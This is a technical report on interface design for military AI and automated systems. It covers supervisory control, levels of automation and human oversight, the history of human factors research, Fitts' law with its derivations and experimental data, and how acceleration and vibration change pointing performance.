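# Designing human-machine interfaces for military AI: Fitts' law, operator workload and the ironies of automation

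## What the operator does and what the interface must support

A human-machine interface consists of the displays, controls, alerts and dialogue through which a person and a machine exchange information. In a military system that person, the operator, may direct an aircraft from a ground station, watch a missile battery engage its targets, or check a computer's recommendation before a commander acts on it. Software now does much of the detecting, sorting and steering that operators once did by hand, and with AI it can also recognise objects in video and propose courses of action. People still watch the displays, choose among options, press the controls and take over when the machine fails. The study of how to fit equipment to its users is called engineering psychology or human factors, among other names.

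### Three kinds of operator

A pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft does little conventional flying. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing the operator's job into five roles: planning the mission, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening to correct it, and learning from the outcome. Poor planning and instruction lead to more monitoring and intervention later. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (National Research Council, 2005), a workshop summary, reports that experimental ground vehicles ran autonomously about 88 per cent of the time and needed human interventions of one to three minutes. That is a light workload with one vehicle, but with several, two may need help at the same moment, and a pilot who is busy with one is not watching the others.

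Air-defence crews now do less by hand and have less time to do it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces this change in the US Army. Gun crews fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so someone had to decide which unit would fire at which target, and computers began to recommend the pairings. The Patriot missile system of the early 1980s built part of this decision logic into the weapon itself. In both Gulf wars, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while its operators monitored. The engagements succeeded, but the system also misclassified tracks (the moving objects it follows) and fired on friendly forces, especially in the 2003 war in Iraq. The hard part of such a crew's job is noticing that the system has misclassified a track and stopping it in time.

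The staff officer sits further from the weapon. Software ranks reports and proposes which sensor to send where or which object deserves a closer look, and the officer compares each proposal with the evidence, then accepts, amends or rejects it. Because this resembles office work, designers risk treating the screen as office software. The National Academies' 2022 report *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* points out that the use of force may follow from many kinds of AI recommendation, including ones that do not themselves release a weapon. Its committee expected people and AI together to outperform either alone only if the people can predict what the system will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input and exert control in time.

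### Interface, workload, awareness and supervision

Hawley and colleagues draw the operator and the machine as a closed loop. The operator perceives the system's state through a display, decides what to do and moves a control by hand. The control alters the process, and the display shows the change. The interface is the boundary that information crosses in both directions. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, used the term "display" for any device that presents information through sight, hearing, touch or another external sense, so a warning horn counts as well as a screen.

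Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's time and attention, compared with what the operator can supply, so the same task can be light for a rested expert and too much for a tired beginner. This report uses *interface load*, which is not a standard term, for the part of workload that comes from operating the displays and controls rather than from the mission. For example, finding the menu that enlarges a picture is interface load, while deciding whether a shape on a road is a lorry or a missile launcher is mission work. A designer can reduce interface load without changing the mission.

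Hawley and colleagues adopt the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. For example, a pilot may see that a fuel gauge reads 18 per cent, understand that the aircraft can no longer finish its route, and anticipate that it must turn back within ten minutes. A screen full of accurate numbers often supports perception well but understanding and projection badly.

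In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes, rather than steering it continuously. Sheridan came to the idea through space flight, where a radio signal can take minutes or hours to arrive, so nobody on the ground can continuously steer a distant craft. His solution was to divide the intelligence between the ground and the craft. In the arrangement he later described, the operator works with one computer, which sends commands to a second computer that runs the machine. The operator sees the process only as the first computer presents it, and Hawley and colleagues group the resulting problems into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill.

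### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often classify systems by the person's role in the decision. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot act until the person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts with nobody in a position to intervene.

Researchers also use "out of the loop" in another sense. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), "out-of-the-loop" problems are the poor performance of people who have lost their grasp of the situation while monitoring automation. An operator whom the manual describes as on the loop can therefore be out of it in this sense. Timing alone can cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system announces an engagement and waits 8 seconds for a veto, but the operator needs 15 seconds to check the track.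 The operator can veto the engagement, but only before finishing the check.

Policy does not settle the operator's role either. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, quoted by the National Academies, called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which the National Academies also cite, reads this as requiring broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not real-time control.

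*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests a single action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator. Level 5 puts the person in the loop, while level 6 puts the person on the loop, provided that the time for a veto is long enough.

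One number for a whole system hides a good deal, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four of them, each with its own level:

- **Information acquisition:** gathering the data, for example by pointing a camera.
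- **Information analysis:** working out what the data mean, for example by labelling an object as a vehicle.
- **Decision and action selection:** choosing what to do about it.
- **Action implementation:** doing it.

The staff officer's software might rank high on the first two functions, only make a suggestion on the third and do nothing on the fourth. Patriot in its automatic mode ranked high on all four. Rating the functions separately matters most when two systems look alike at the moment of approval. Both may wait for the operator to press a button, but if one shows the original video and the other shows only the label "hostile vehicle", the second system's operator cannot check the analysis before approving it.

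According to the National Academies, some researchers call scales of levels of automation unscientific and object that they fix the division of labour permanently and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Endsley and the engineer David Kaber reply that the levels define "semi-autonomous" exactly, help to predict effects on workload and awareness, and can change during a task. A Patriot operator, for example, changed the level in the middle of a battle by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode. Sheridan calls this *trading* control, as opposed to *sharing* it, where person and computer handle different parts of the job at the same time. The critics still have a point, because level 5 requires the operator's approval without specifying whether the operator has the time or the evidence to refuse.

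### How the field began

Before the Second World War, engineers designed machines, and psychologists selected and trained people to use them. Fitts, who headed the psychology branch of the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio, complained that psychologists had usually treated the engineer's product as fixed. That approach became hard to maintain during the war.

*How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes the best-known case. Well-trained American crews kept having landing accidents in aircraft that worked as designed, especially the B-17 bomber. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the laboratory, noticed that the controls for the flaps and the landing gear were side by side and almost indistinguishable. Pilots under stress raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. Pilots of the C-47 transport, which had separate controls that worked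 differently, did not make this mistake, which suggested that the fault lay in the cockpit rather than the pilots. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the confusion almost disappeared.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones collected accounts of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, through interviews and written reports. According to Walsh, they found that many "pilot errors" were faults of cockpit design, and that practically all pilots admitted to such errors, whatever their experience or skill. A postwar newspaper article, *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, describes similar findings from an unnamed Air Force study. Half of the reported errors involved using the wrong control, and one error in eight involved confusing the flaps with the wheels.

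In a companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, Fitts and Jones (1947) sorted 270 accounts of misread instruments and misunderstood signals into nine categories. The most common single error, misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, made up 13 per cent of the total. Another 17 per cent were reversals, in which the pilot read an instrument the wrong way round and then made the problem worse by trying to correct it. Fitts and Jones thought that proper design could remove most such errors, but only after much more research on what people need from a display.

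The percentages in these surveys describe errors that volunteers remembered and reported, so they cannot give a rate of error per flight. Chapanis's comparison of aircraft is better evidence of cause. The categories still fit fairly well outside aviation. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied them to cars and computers and found very similar control errors in both, although the categories for reading instruments fit less well.

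Fitts also gave a numerical reason for starting with the human side. If the errors of person and machine are independent, their squares add:

total error² = human error² + machine error²

With a human error of 50 units and a machine error of 10, the total error is √(2,500 + 100), or about 51. Eliminating the machine error would reduce the total by only 2 per cent, while halving the human error to 25 would reduce it to about 27. This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, but automation can make them correlated, as when software mislabels a track and the operator believes the label.

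Fitts' law (1954) predicts how long a person takes to move to a target. It is easy to confuse with the Fitts list (1951), which compares what people do well with what machines do well.

### A worked case: one pilot, four aircraft, one touchscreen

A single case shows how the calculations fit together. **All of its figures are invented** to keep the arithmetic easy, and they describe no real system.

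One pilot sits at a ground station with one touchscreen and supervises four uncrewed aircraft, each searching its own stretch of road. The aircraft fly their routes unaided. Onboard software searches the video for vehicles. When it finds one or meets a problem it cannot solve, it sends the pilot a request with a recommendation. The pilot selects the aircraft, looks at the picture, and approves, changes or rejects the recommendation. The pilot is therefore on the loop for flying but in the loop for responding to requests.

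| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Aircraft under one pilot | 4 |
| Width of an on-screen button | 20 mm |
| Distance the finger travels to reach it | 140 mm |
| Touches needed to deal with one request | 6 |
| Time an aircraft flies acceptably without attention | 150 s |
| Pilot's time per request | 30 s |
| Part of that time spent working the touchscreen | 10 s |

If no request has to wait, each aircraft's cycle takes 150 + 30 = 180 seconds. Four aircraft take 4 × 30 = 120 seconds of the pilot's time per cycle, so the pilot is busy for two thirds of the time. The interface load is 4 × 10 = 40 of those 120 seconds, or 22 per cent of the cycle. The pilot spends the other 80 seconds on the main task of looking and judging.

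On average, that leaves the operator one free minute in every three, but aircraft still have to wait when their requests overlap. If two call at once, one waits half a minute, and if all four do, the last waits a minute and a half.

### The order of the design steps

It is tempting to begin with the number of aircraft, because that is the figure a buyer asks about. It depends on nearly everything else, so the work goes better in this order:

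1. Predict how long each action on the interface takes, and correct the prediction for vibration, acceleration and the type of control.
2. Add the time to notice, choose and switch between tasks, and measure the operator's workload.
3. Decide which functions to hand to the machine and to what level, then count the work that remains, including the checking that automation creates.
4. Set how many machines one operator supervises.
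5. Design how the operator reviews and approves recommendations, and how the operator keeps the awareness and skill to take over.
6. Test the whole arrangement with real operators, machine failures included. If the pilot in the worked case turns out to need 45 seconds per request and not 30, four aircraft fill the pilot's time almost completely, and the designer has to go back to the first step.

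## Predicting how long a pointing action takes: Fitts' law

The pilot in the worked case touches the screen six times for each request, so a designer first needs to know how long one touch takes. Fitts' law estimates this from the target's distance and width. A small, distant button takes longer to hit than a large, near one, and the law lets a designer calculate how much longer, so two layouts can be compared before anyone builds them.

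### Distance as signal, width as noise

The idea came from telecommunications. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry:

C = B × log₂(S/N + 1)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. With a strong signal and little noise, a receiver can tell many different messages apart.

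Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, treated the human arm as such a channel. People who try to repeat a movement never stop at exactly the same spot, and this scatter limits how many different movements they can reliably produce. In his analogy the distance corresponds to the signal. The width of the target, which is the scatter that the task tolerates, corresponds to the noise. This gave him an index of difficulty, in bits:

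ID = log₂(2A/W)

A is the distance to the centre of the target and W is the target's width along the direction of movement. The index is the number of times 2A must be halved to reach W. For a target a quarter of an inch wide and 16 inches away, 2A is 32 inches, the range from the starting point to a point equally far beyond the target. Halving 32 inches seven times leaves a quarter of an inch, so the index is 7 bits. Doubling the distance adds one bit, and so does halving the width. Fitts admitted that his choice of range was arbitrary, and he used 2A rather than A partly to keep the index above zero in practical tasks.

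Dividing the index by the movement time gives a rate in bits per second, which researchers now call throughput. Fitts expected this rate to stay roughly constant for a given limb and type of movement, so a task with twice as many bits would take about twice as long.

### The 1954 experiments

The US Air Force paid for part of the work through a contract with Ohio State University. Sixteen right-handed male students each tapped two metal plates alternately with a stylus for 15 seconds at a time. Fitts tested all sixteen combinations of four plate widths, from a quarter of an inch to 2 inches, and four distances, from 2 to 16 inches. Extra plates on either side of each target recorded overshoots and undershoots. He told the men to put accuracy before speed, and they missed on only 1.2 per cent of their taps.

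The average time per tap rose from 180 milliseconds (ms) at 1 bit to 731 ms at 7 bits. MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, a handbook chapter, reanalysed the published averages and found a mean throughput of 10.1 bits per second. A straight line explained 96.6 per cent of the variance in movement time (MT):

MT = a + b × ID

The constant a is the time when the difficulty is zero, and b is the extra time for each bit of difficulty. For these sixteen averages, a is about 13 ms and b is about 95 ms. Most people now call this equation Fitts' law, although MacKenzie points out that it does not appear in the 1954 paper. The line closely fits averages over many taps by sixteen men, but a single tap by one man could fall well off it.

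Four of the sixteen tasks had the same index, 4 bits, but differed in scale. The men took 392 ms per tap with quarter-inch plates 2 inches apart and 388 ms with 2-inch plates 16 inches apart. The two intermediate tasks took 372 and 357 ms. The time varied by less than a tenth over an eightfold change of scale, which is good support for using the ratio of distance to width.

The men repeated the tapping with a stylus that weighed a pound instead of an ounce, and their time on the hardest task rose only from 731 to 781 ms. Fitts concluded that the main limit was control of the movement rather than muscle strength. He then had sixteen other men move washers from one pin to another, and twenty students, half of them women, move pins between holes. Neither task permitted errors. The best rates in all the tasks were between about 10 and 12 bits per second, but throughput was lower at the extremes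 and only 5.6 bits per second in the easiest tapping task.

### Why the formula changed

That easiest task exposed a weakness. The fitted line predicts about 108 ms for it, and the men took 180. In 1960 the psychologist Alan Welford proposed log₂(A/W + 0.5), which fitted easy tasks better. The version that most researchers on human-computer interaction now use, known as the Shannon form, is closer to the original theorem:

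ID = log₂(A/W + 1)

*Movement Time Prediction in Human-Computer Interfaces* (MacKenzie, 1992) gives three reasons for preferring the Shannon form. It fits the observations slightly better, it has the same structure as Shannon's theorem, and it never produces a negative difficulty. Fitts relied on an approximation that holds only when the signal is much larger than the noise, yet in his easiest task the distance and the width were equal. His formula can produce negative values in practice. In one experiment, people pointed at a string of text 6 cm wide from 2 cm away, a task that Fitts' formula rates at −0.58 bits and the Shannon form at +0.42.

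*Adaptique* (2025), which describes a virtual-reality system that changes the selection method to suit the situation, still predicts speed with the original form, log₂(2A/W). Either form can rank two layouts. But for small, distant targets the original gives almost one bit more than the other, so switching forms changes the calculated throughput even when the operator's performance is the same.

Researchers can calculate throughput by dividing the index of difficulty by the movement time, as Fitts did in 1954, or by taking 1/b, the reciprocal of the slope. The results are similar if the intercept, a, is close to zero. Card, English and Burr's 1978 study of the mouse had an intercept of more than a second, and MacKenzie shows that its data yield 2.0 bits per second by division and 10.4 from the slope. Division is safer because the slope ignores the fixed part of the movement time.

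A more fundamental disagreement is over the information analogy. Some researchers give distance and width separate terms, which can improve the fit. MacKenzie objects that an equation without a term in bits has no throughput and is a different model, not a better version of Fitts' law. Throughput matters to someone comparing devices, but a designer who only wants to predict movement times has little reason to reject the equation that fits best.

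### A worked example

Suppose an operator must move a cursor 200 mm to a button 15 mm wide. The Shannon form gives

ID = log₂(200/15 + 1) = 3.84 bits

Widening the button to 30 mm lowers the index to log₂(200/30 + 1) = 2.94 bits. Moving the original button to a distance of 100 mm has the same effect, because the index depends only on the ratio of distance to width.

To convert bits into time, the designer needs values for a and b. One mouse model that MacKenzie uses is MT = 230 + 166 × ID, in milliseconds. It predicts 868 ms for the narrow button and 718 ms for the wide one, or 150 ms less per selection.

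The saving depends heavily on the constants. MacKenzie lists six published models for the mouse, with slopes from 83 to 430 ms per bit. Doubling the width of this button would save roughly 80 ms with the lowest slope and 400 ms with the highest. The tasks differed between studies, and some probably included fixed steps such as a button press. Constants taken from other studies are good enough for choosing between two layouts, but to promise that an operator will finish in a given time, the designer has to measure operators on the actual equipment.

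### Allowing for misses: effective width

Anyone can move faster by aiming carelessly. If one group is quick and often misses while another is slow and rarely misses, movement times alone cannot show which has the better device. The usual correction replaces the width that the designer drew with the width that people actually used:

effective width = 4.133 × standard deviation of the hits

The standard deviation measures how far the end points scatter along the direction of movement. The factor 4.133 is √(2πe), which comes from information theory. End points that follow a bell curve carry as much uncertainty as end points spread evenly over a band 4.133 standard deviations wide. Such a band, centred on the target, contains about 96 per cent of a bell curve, which is why researchers assume an error rate of 4 per cent. This rate follows from the mathematics and does not imply that one miss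 in 25 is acceptable, especially on a weapon's controls.

In the worked example, suppose the hits have a standard deviation of 3 mm. The effective width is then 12.4 mm instead of 15 mm, which raises the index from 3.84 to 4.10 bits. The calculated throughput is also higher, because the operator was more precise than the button required.

Yamanaka and MacKenzie (2026), in *Normalizing Speed-accuracy Biases in 2D Pointing Tasks*, tested the correction by asking 346 mouse users to work accurately, fast, or with a balance of the two. The average time fell from 864 ms in the accurate condition to 720 ms in the fast one, while misses rose from 1.3 to 7.7 per cent. Corrected throughput differed by only about 5 per cent. A single line fitted to the data from all three conditions explained 87 per cent of the variance with the drawn width and 97 per cent with the effective width.

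The correction works for ordinary haste, but Yamanaka and MacKenzie also cite an experiment by Olafsdottir and colleagues, with instructions as extreme as "max speed", in which throughput ranged from 6 to 10 bits per second. An operator under attack may be closer to those conditions than to ordinary haste.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure scatter on a flat screen, where a hit can be off to the side as well as too long or too short. In 2011, Wobbrock and colleagues proposed counting both directions. Yamanaka and MacKenzie found that scatter along the line of movement alone corrected better for haste, though not reliably in small studies. Counting both directions gave the steadier throughput in 199 of the 1,000 random samples of 20 people they drew from their data.

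### The standard pointing test

The international standard ISO 9241-411 describes how to test pointing devices. Older papers cite it as ISO 9241-9, its number until 2012. In its best-known task, the participant selects the highlighted target in a ring of circular targets. After each selection, the highlight moves to a target on the far side of the ring, so the distance stays nearly the same while the direction changes. The tester repeats this with other ring and target sizes, calculates the throughput for each unbroken sequence of selections, and averages the results.

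The standard made results easier to compare. *Effects of Virtual Controller Representation and Virtuality on Selection Performance* (2025) gives the consensus figure for a mouse as about 4.5 bits per second. MacKenzie measured 6.85 bits per second with sixteen people using a touchscreen phone. The figure was 7.43 when they tapped back and forth and 6.27 when they tapped targets arranged in a ring. These phone figures are for people sitting still with the phone on a desk.

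Throughput is also a useful check on claims about AI. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people expected to perform better with sham AI assistance for a mouse. Their throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse and 5.57 with one of the supposedly assisted ones, and the conditions did not differ significantly. A buyer of a real pointing aid should ask for throughput measured with and without the aid.

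### Design rules and the crowded screen

Frequently used buttons should be large and close to where the hand or cursor already is. Fitts' law uses the target's width along the direction of approach. A menu item 60 mm wide and 6 mm high is therefore a 60 mm target from the side but a 6 mm target from above. MacKenzie recommends using the smaller dimension as a simple approximation.

A button at the edge of the screen is easier to hit with a mouse because the cursor stops there, so the operator can overshoot without missing. In a corner, the operator can overshoot both horizontally and vertically. The benefit disappears on a touchscreen, where nothing stops the finger, and at an edge where the cursor passes to a second monitor.

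Each separate movement adds the fixed time a again. With the mouse model above, one movement of 4 bits takes 894 ms, while two movements of 2 bits take 1,124 ms in total. MacKenzie used this kind of calculation to compare three ways of deleting a file on an Apple Macintosh once the cursor is at the icon. The predicted times are 882 ms for dragging the icon to the wastebasket, 728 ms for clicking on the wastebasket, and 528 ms for striking through the icon with a short stroke.

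The fastest method is not always the right one, because an operator could easily strike something out by accident. For an irreversible command, a designer may want an extra step, such as a confirmation button, to give the operator time to reconsider. The same equation predicts that a button 15 mm wide and 200 mm away adds about 0.9 seconds of movement, plus whatever time the operator spends reconsidering.

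Fitts' law predicts that enlarging every button in a row saves no time when moving between them. If ten equal buttons sit side by side, the distance from the middle of the first to the middle of the last is nine button widths, whatever that width is, so the index is log₂(9 + 1) = 3.32 bits. Doubling the width and height of all ten also doubles the distances, which leaves the index unchanged. The buttons then take up four times the area, which the operator may need for a map or a video picture. Enlarging helps when the designer limits it to the few controls that operators use most or need most urgently.

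The argument fails for very small buttons because fingers stay the same size when the screen shrinks. The narrowest targets in MacKenzie's phone study were about 6 mm wide, and smaller ones had produced very high error rates in pilot tests. A designer should set a minimum button size first and apply the ratio above it.

### Following a path

Some actions require the operator to stay on course the whole way, for example moving through nested menus or drawing a route between two restricted zones. The steering law covers these. For a straight corridor of length A and constant width W,

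T = a + b × (A/W)

For a corridor of varying width, the ratio becomes a sum over the whole path: T = a + b × ∫ ds/W(s), where W(s) is the width at position s along the path. The constants a and b differ from those for pointing.

Nicolas Rashevsky in 1959 and Colin Drury in 1971 each found versions of this law, and Johnny Accot and Shumin Zhai derived it from Fitts' law in 1997. Accot and Zhai placed N gates along the corridor, A/N apart, and treated each one as a small pointing task of log₂(A/(NW) + 1) bits. As N increases, each logarithm becomes almost proportional to A/(NW), so the total over all N gates becomes proportional to A/W.

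Steering time depends much more strongly on width than pointing time does, because its formula has no logarithm. Halving the width of a button adds at most one bit to the difficulty of a pointing task, but halving the width of a corridor doubles the variable part of the steering time. Zooming in on the map does not help in principle, because it lengthens the route as much as it widens the corridor. It does help to let the operator mark a few points and have software join them, because this replaces steering with pointing.

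### Pointing with the head, eyes and hands

Headsets let operators point without a mouse or screen, and researchers have adapted the ISO ring for them. *Ageing, Digital Literacy, and Interaction Modality in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2026), for instance, uses it for selection by eye, head, controller beam and direct touch. Sultana, Gonzalez and Teather (2026), in *Comparing Controller-Free Pointing Techniques Across Depth for 2D Selection in Augmented Reality*, compared five pointing methods in a study of 20 people, with targets 2, 6 and 10 metres away. Participants confirmed each selection by pinching the fingers of their other hand.

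| Pointing with | Average time (s) | Misses (%) | Throughput (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.43 | 5.8 | 2.41 |
| Eyes | 1.55 | 14.3 | 2.53 |
| Forearm | 2.38 | 17.6 | 1.48 |
| Wrist | 2.43 | 16.9 | 1.47 |
| Finger | 2.93 | 24.6 | 1.21 |

Fitts' law still described the times well, explaining at least 88 per cent of the variance for every method. Pointing with the eyes was fastest at 2 metres, taking 1.14 seconds, but took 2.00 seconds at 10 metres. Pointing with the head took about 1.5 seconds at both distances. Eye pointing slowed partly because Sultana and colleagues kept the targets the same physical size, so they looked smaller from further away. The study did not include a handheld controller for comparison.

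Eye pointing had slightly higher throughput than head pointing but more than twice the error rate, so throughput alone would mislead a designer. The error rate should count for more where a wrong selection could send a sensor or a weapon to the wrong place.

*The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (Dastgheib and Pourmahdian, 2026) compared ordinary mouse pointing with simulated gaze in 69 people. To simulate gaze, software added the lag, jitter and brief freezes of gaze tracking to a mouse cursor, and participants selected a target by holding the cursor on it for half a second. Throughput was similar, at 5.17 bits per second for the mouse and 4.73 for simulated gaze, but the error rate was 1.8 per cent for the mouse and 19.1 per cent for simulated gaze.

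Nearly all the mouse errors were misses, but 99 per cent of the errors with simulated gaze were false activations. Dastgheib and Pourmahdian link these to the "Midas touch" problem, in which an interface selects whatever the user looks at, even if the user did not mean to choose it. The simulation may exaggerate the rate, but the problem is real for approving recommendations, because an operator has to look at a target to decide against it.

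### What the law leaves out

Fitts' law describes rapid, aimed movement towards a target that the operator has already found. It does not apply to drawing or handwriting, and it fits some devices badly, such as joysticks that sense force and hardly move. It also needs separate corrections for vibration, acceleration and cockpit controls.

For Fitts' law to apply, the target also has to be in view. *Looking Around by Looking Around* (2026), a study of using eye movements to turn the view in virtual reality, explains that pointing experiments keep the target visible so that people can correct their aim as they move. Bringing something into view is a different task.

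Moving targets, such as aircraft tracks on a radar display, are another difficulty. A 2016 model of "temporal pointing" covers targets that people can select only during a short interval, including ones that move towards a selection area. It replaces distance with the wait before the target can be selected, and width with the length of the interval. It predicts how often people miss rather than how long they take.

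The law's largest omission is the time before and after the movement, since the equation has no term for noticing a request, choosing among options (which has a law of its own) or checking the result. In the worked case, a 20 mm button 140 mm away has an index of log₂(140/20 + 1) = 3 bits. At the 6.27 bits per second that MacKenzie measured on the ring, one touch takes about half a second and six take about three seconds. These times are rough because the longest movement on his phone was only about 50 mm. The pilot spends 10 seconds per request on the touchscreen, so about seven of those seconds go on something other than moving the finger.

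Doubling the width of every button, if there were room, would save about 0.8 seconds per request. Removing two of the six touches would save about one second of movement, plus the time the pilot spends finding those two buttons and waiting for the screen to respond.

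## Correcting the prediction for motion, acceleration and the control device

The half-second touch time predicted for the pilot in the worked case is based on measurements of people who sat still with a phone on a desk. In a turning aircraft the arm becomes heavier. In a helicopter or an armoured vehicle the screen and the finger shake, and in a fighter the pilot often moves a cursor with a small stick instead of touching the screen. Fitts' law still describes most of these cases well, but its constants change. The error rate needs a separate check, because vibration can multiply a touchscreen's errors while throughput falls only moderately.

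### Pointing with a heavier arm

Pilots measure acceleration in multiples of normal gravity, or g. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees the load is 2 g, so an arm that weighs 4 kg feels like 8 kg. *Future Flight Decks* (Avsar, Fischer and Rodden, 2016) imitated this effect in a laboratory. Ten male postgraduate students tapped rings of targets on a fixed 19-inch touchscreen. The researchers weighed each student's arm and loaded a wristband to double or triple the arm's weight.

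| Simulated load | Throughput (bits/s) | Time per tap (ms) | Misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 8.33 | 347 | 4.0 |
| 2 g | 7.76 | 382 | 3.3 |
| 3 g | 6.66 | 449 | 2.7 |

Movement time rose by 10 per cent at 2 g and 29 per cent at 3 g according to the paper's table, although the change is described as a "decrease" in the text. The students missed less often because they moved more slowly. Throughput accounts for precision as well as speed, so it fell by only 20 per cent at 3 g. One student also tried a simulated 4 g, at which his throughput was half its normal value.

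Avsar and colleagues fitted a separate line to each condition, in milliseconds:

- 1 g: MT = 53.8 + 100.0 × ID
- 2 g: MT = 22.7 + 124.5 × ID
- 3 g: MT = 49.4 + 133.1 × ID

The previous section's button, 15 mm wide and 200 mm away, has an index of 3.84 bits. The lines predict a time of about 438 ms for it at 1 g, 501 ms at 2 g and 560 ms at 3 g. Doubling the width to 30 mm lowers the index to 2.94 bits and the predicted time at 3 g to about 440 ms, which roughly cancels the effect of 3 g on speed for this button. The students never used a target wider than 20 mm, but 2.94 bits is within the range of difficulty they covered.

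Because the slope is steeper at 3 g, the extra load slows difficult movements more than easy ones, adding about 29 ms to a 1-bit movement and 128 ms to a 4-bit movement.

Time per tap also leaves out fatigue. The students could rest when they wanted. Including rests, they took 23 per cent longer to finish at 2 g and 38 per cent longer at 3 g. They described 3 g as painful. At 4 g they expected to manage one sequence of 13 taps before having to rest the arm.

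A weighted wristband loads only the arm, whereas a centrifuge swings a cabin in a circle and loads the whole body. In a real turn, the head, neck and trunk also become heavier, and blood pressure in the brain can fall. Avsar and colleagues cite an experiment in which acceleration worsened people's tracing, system monitoring and resource management. Real flight could therefore be harder than the laboratory task, although fighter pilots are fitter than most students. The wristband also adds mass that the student has to start and stop with every movement, whereas acceleration makes the arm heavier without adding mass.

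Avsar and colleagues recommended repeating the work in a centrifuge. They knew of only one earlier study of touchscreens under acceleration, which Le Pape and Vatrapu conducted in an aerobatic aircraft in 2009. They attached a mobile device to each participant's thigh and measured responses between −2 g and +3 g. Participants took about 20 per cent longer at 3 g than at 1 g, compared with 29 per cent for the wristband. The difference may come from the position of the screen, since participants could reach their thigh without holding up an outstretched arm. Participants were also faster at −2 g than in level flight, which looks like an effect of practice because −2 g always came last.

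Avsar and colleagues estimate from their results that the break-even point for a fixed touchscreen lies between 2 g and 3 g. They recommend physical controls on the stick or throttle above that point. Their test used ten students with weights on their wrists, which is weak evidence for an exact limit, so a designer should use this range to decide which loads to test.

### Pointing on a moving platform

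Vibration moves the finger and the screen by different amounts, so a well-aimed tap can miss its target. A hand resting on a trackball moves with it, and the cursor stays still when the operator pauses. Vibration should therefore harm touch input more than trackball input, and experiments confirm this.

*Avionic Touchscreen Interaction under Vibration* (2023) describes a test in which 24 people used four touchscreens in a cockpit layout, both without vibration and with the vibration of a helicopter in level flight. Some people started with vibration and others without. The paper also summarises earlier experiments, in which Lin and colleagues (2010) imitated the slow motion of a ship, and Xie and colleagues (2023) had people hold a simulated aircraft steady while entering values, with and without turbulence. The table gives throughput in bits per second.

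| Setting | Control | Still | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter vibration | Touchscreen | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Ship motion | Touchscreen | 8.2 | about 4 |
| Ship motion | Mouse | 6.3 | about 4 |
| Ship motion | Trackball | 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Turbulence, while flying | Touchscreen | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Turbulence, while flying | Physical keyboard | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Turbulence, while flying | Rotary knob | 1.6 | 1.1 |

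The tasks and formulas differed between settings, so the figures can be compared only within each setting. In both experiments that compared several controls, the touchscreen lost the largest share of its throughput but still had higher throughput than the trackball or the knob. It did worse than the other devices on errors. In ship motion, its errors rose from 2 to 14 per cent, while the mouse and trackball stayed at about 2 per cent or below. In the helicopter test, touchscreen errors rose from 10.3 to 16.6 per cent.

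In *Turbulent Touch*, Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2017) tested when touch loses its advantage over a trackball. Eighteen people, mostly students and no pilots, sat on a motion platform with a 21.5-inch touchscreen and a trackball. The strongest vibration, about 2.2 m/s², is rated "very uncomfortable" on the international scale. With targets 16 mm wide, a selection took 1.18 seconds by touch and 1.51 seconds by trackball, averaged over all levels of vibration. With 8 mm targets the averages were almost equal, but touch was faster when the platform was still and slower when it shook hard.

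Nobody selected a wrong target with the trackball, but with touch, 10.4 per cent of selections of small targets under strong vibration were wrong. This figure excludes accidental second taps within a fifth of a second and taps on the empty space between targets. In a short follow-up with four people and somewhat larger targets, Cockburn and colleagues counted every stray tap and found 0.69 per selection. On a crowded screen where buttons fill the space between targets, some of those otherwise harmless misses become wrong commands.

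Touch remained faster than the trackball in two tasks even under strong vibration. People entered a three-digit number in 3.4 seconds on a touch keypad with keys 26 mm wide and in 5.2 seconds with a trackball. Moving and enlarging a map took 8.5 seconds by touch and 14.5 seconds by trackball.

Sliders and dials worked poorly by touch, because a finger that bounces off the glass ends the drag in the wrong place. When the platform shook hard, people using touch made nearly two errors per setting on a slider with 128 positions. On a dial with as many positions, they made 1.69 errors by touch and 0.33 by trackball. A keypad is a better way to enter an exact value in a moving vehicle.

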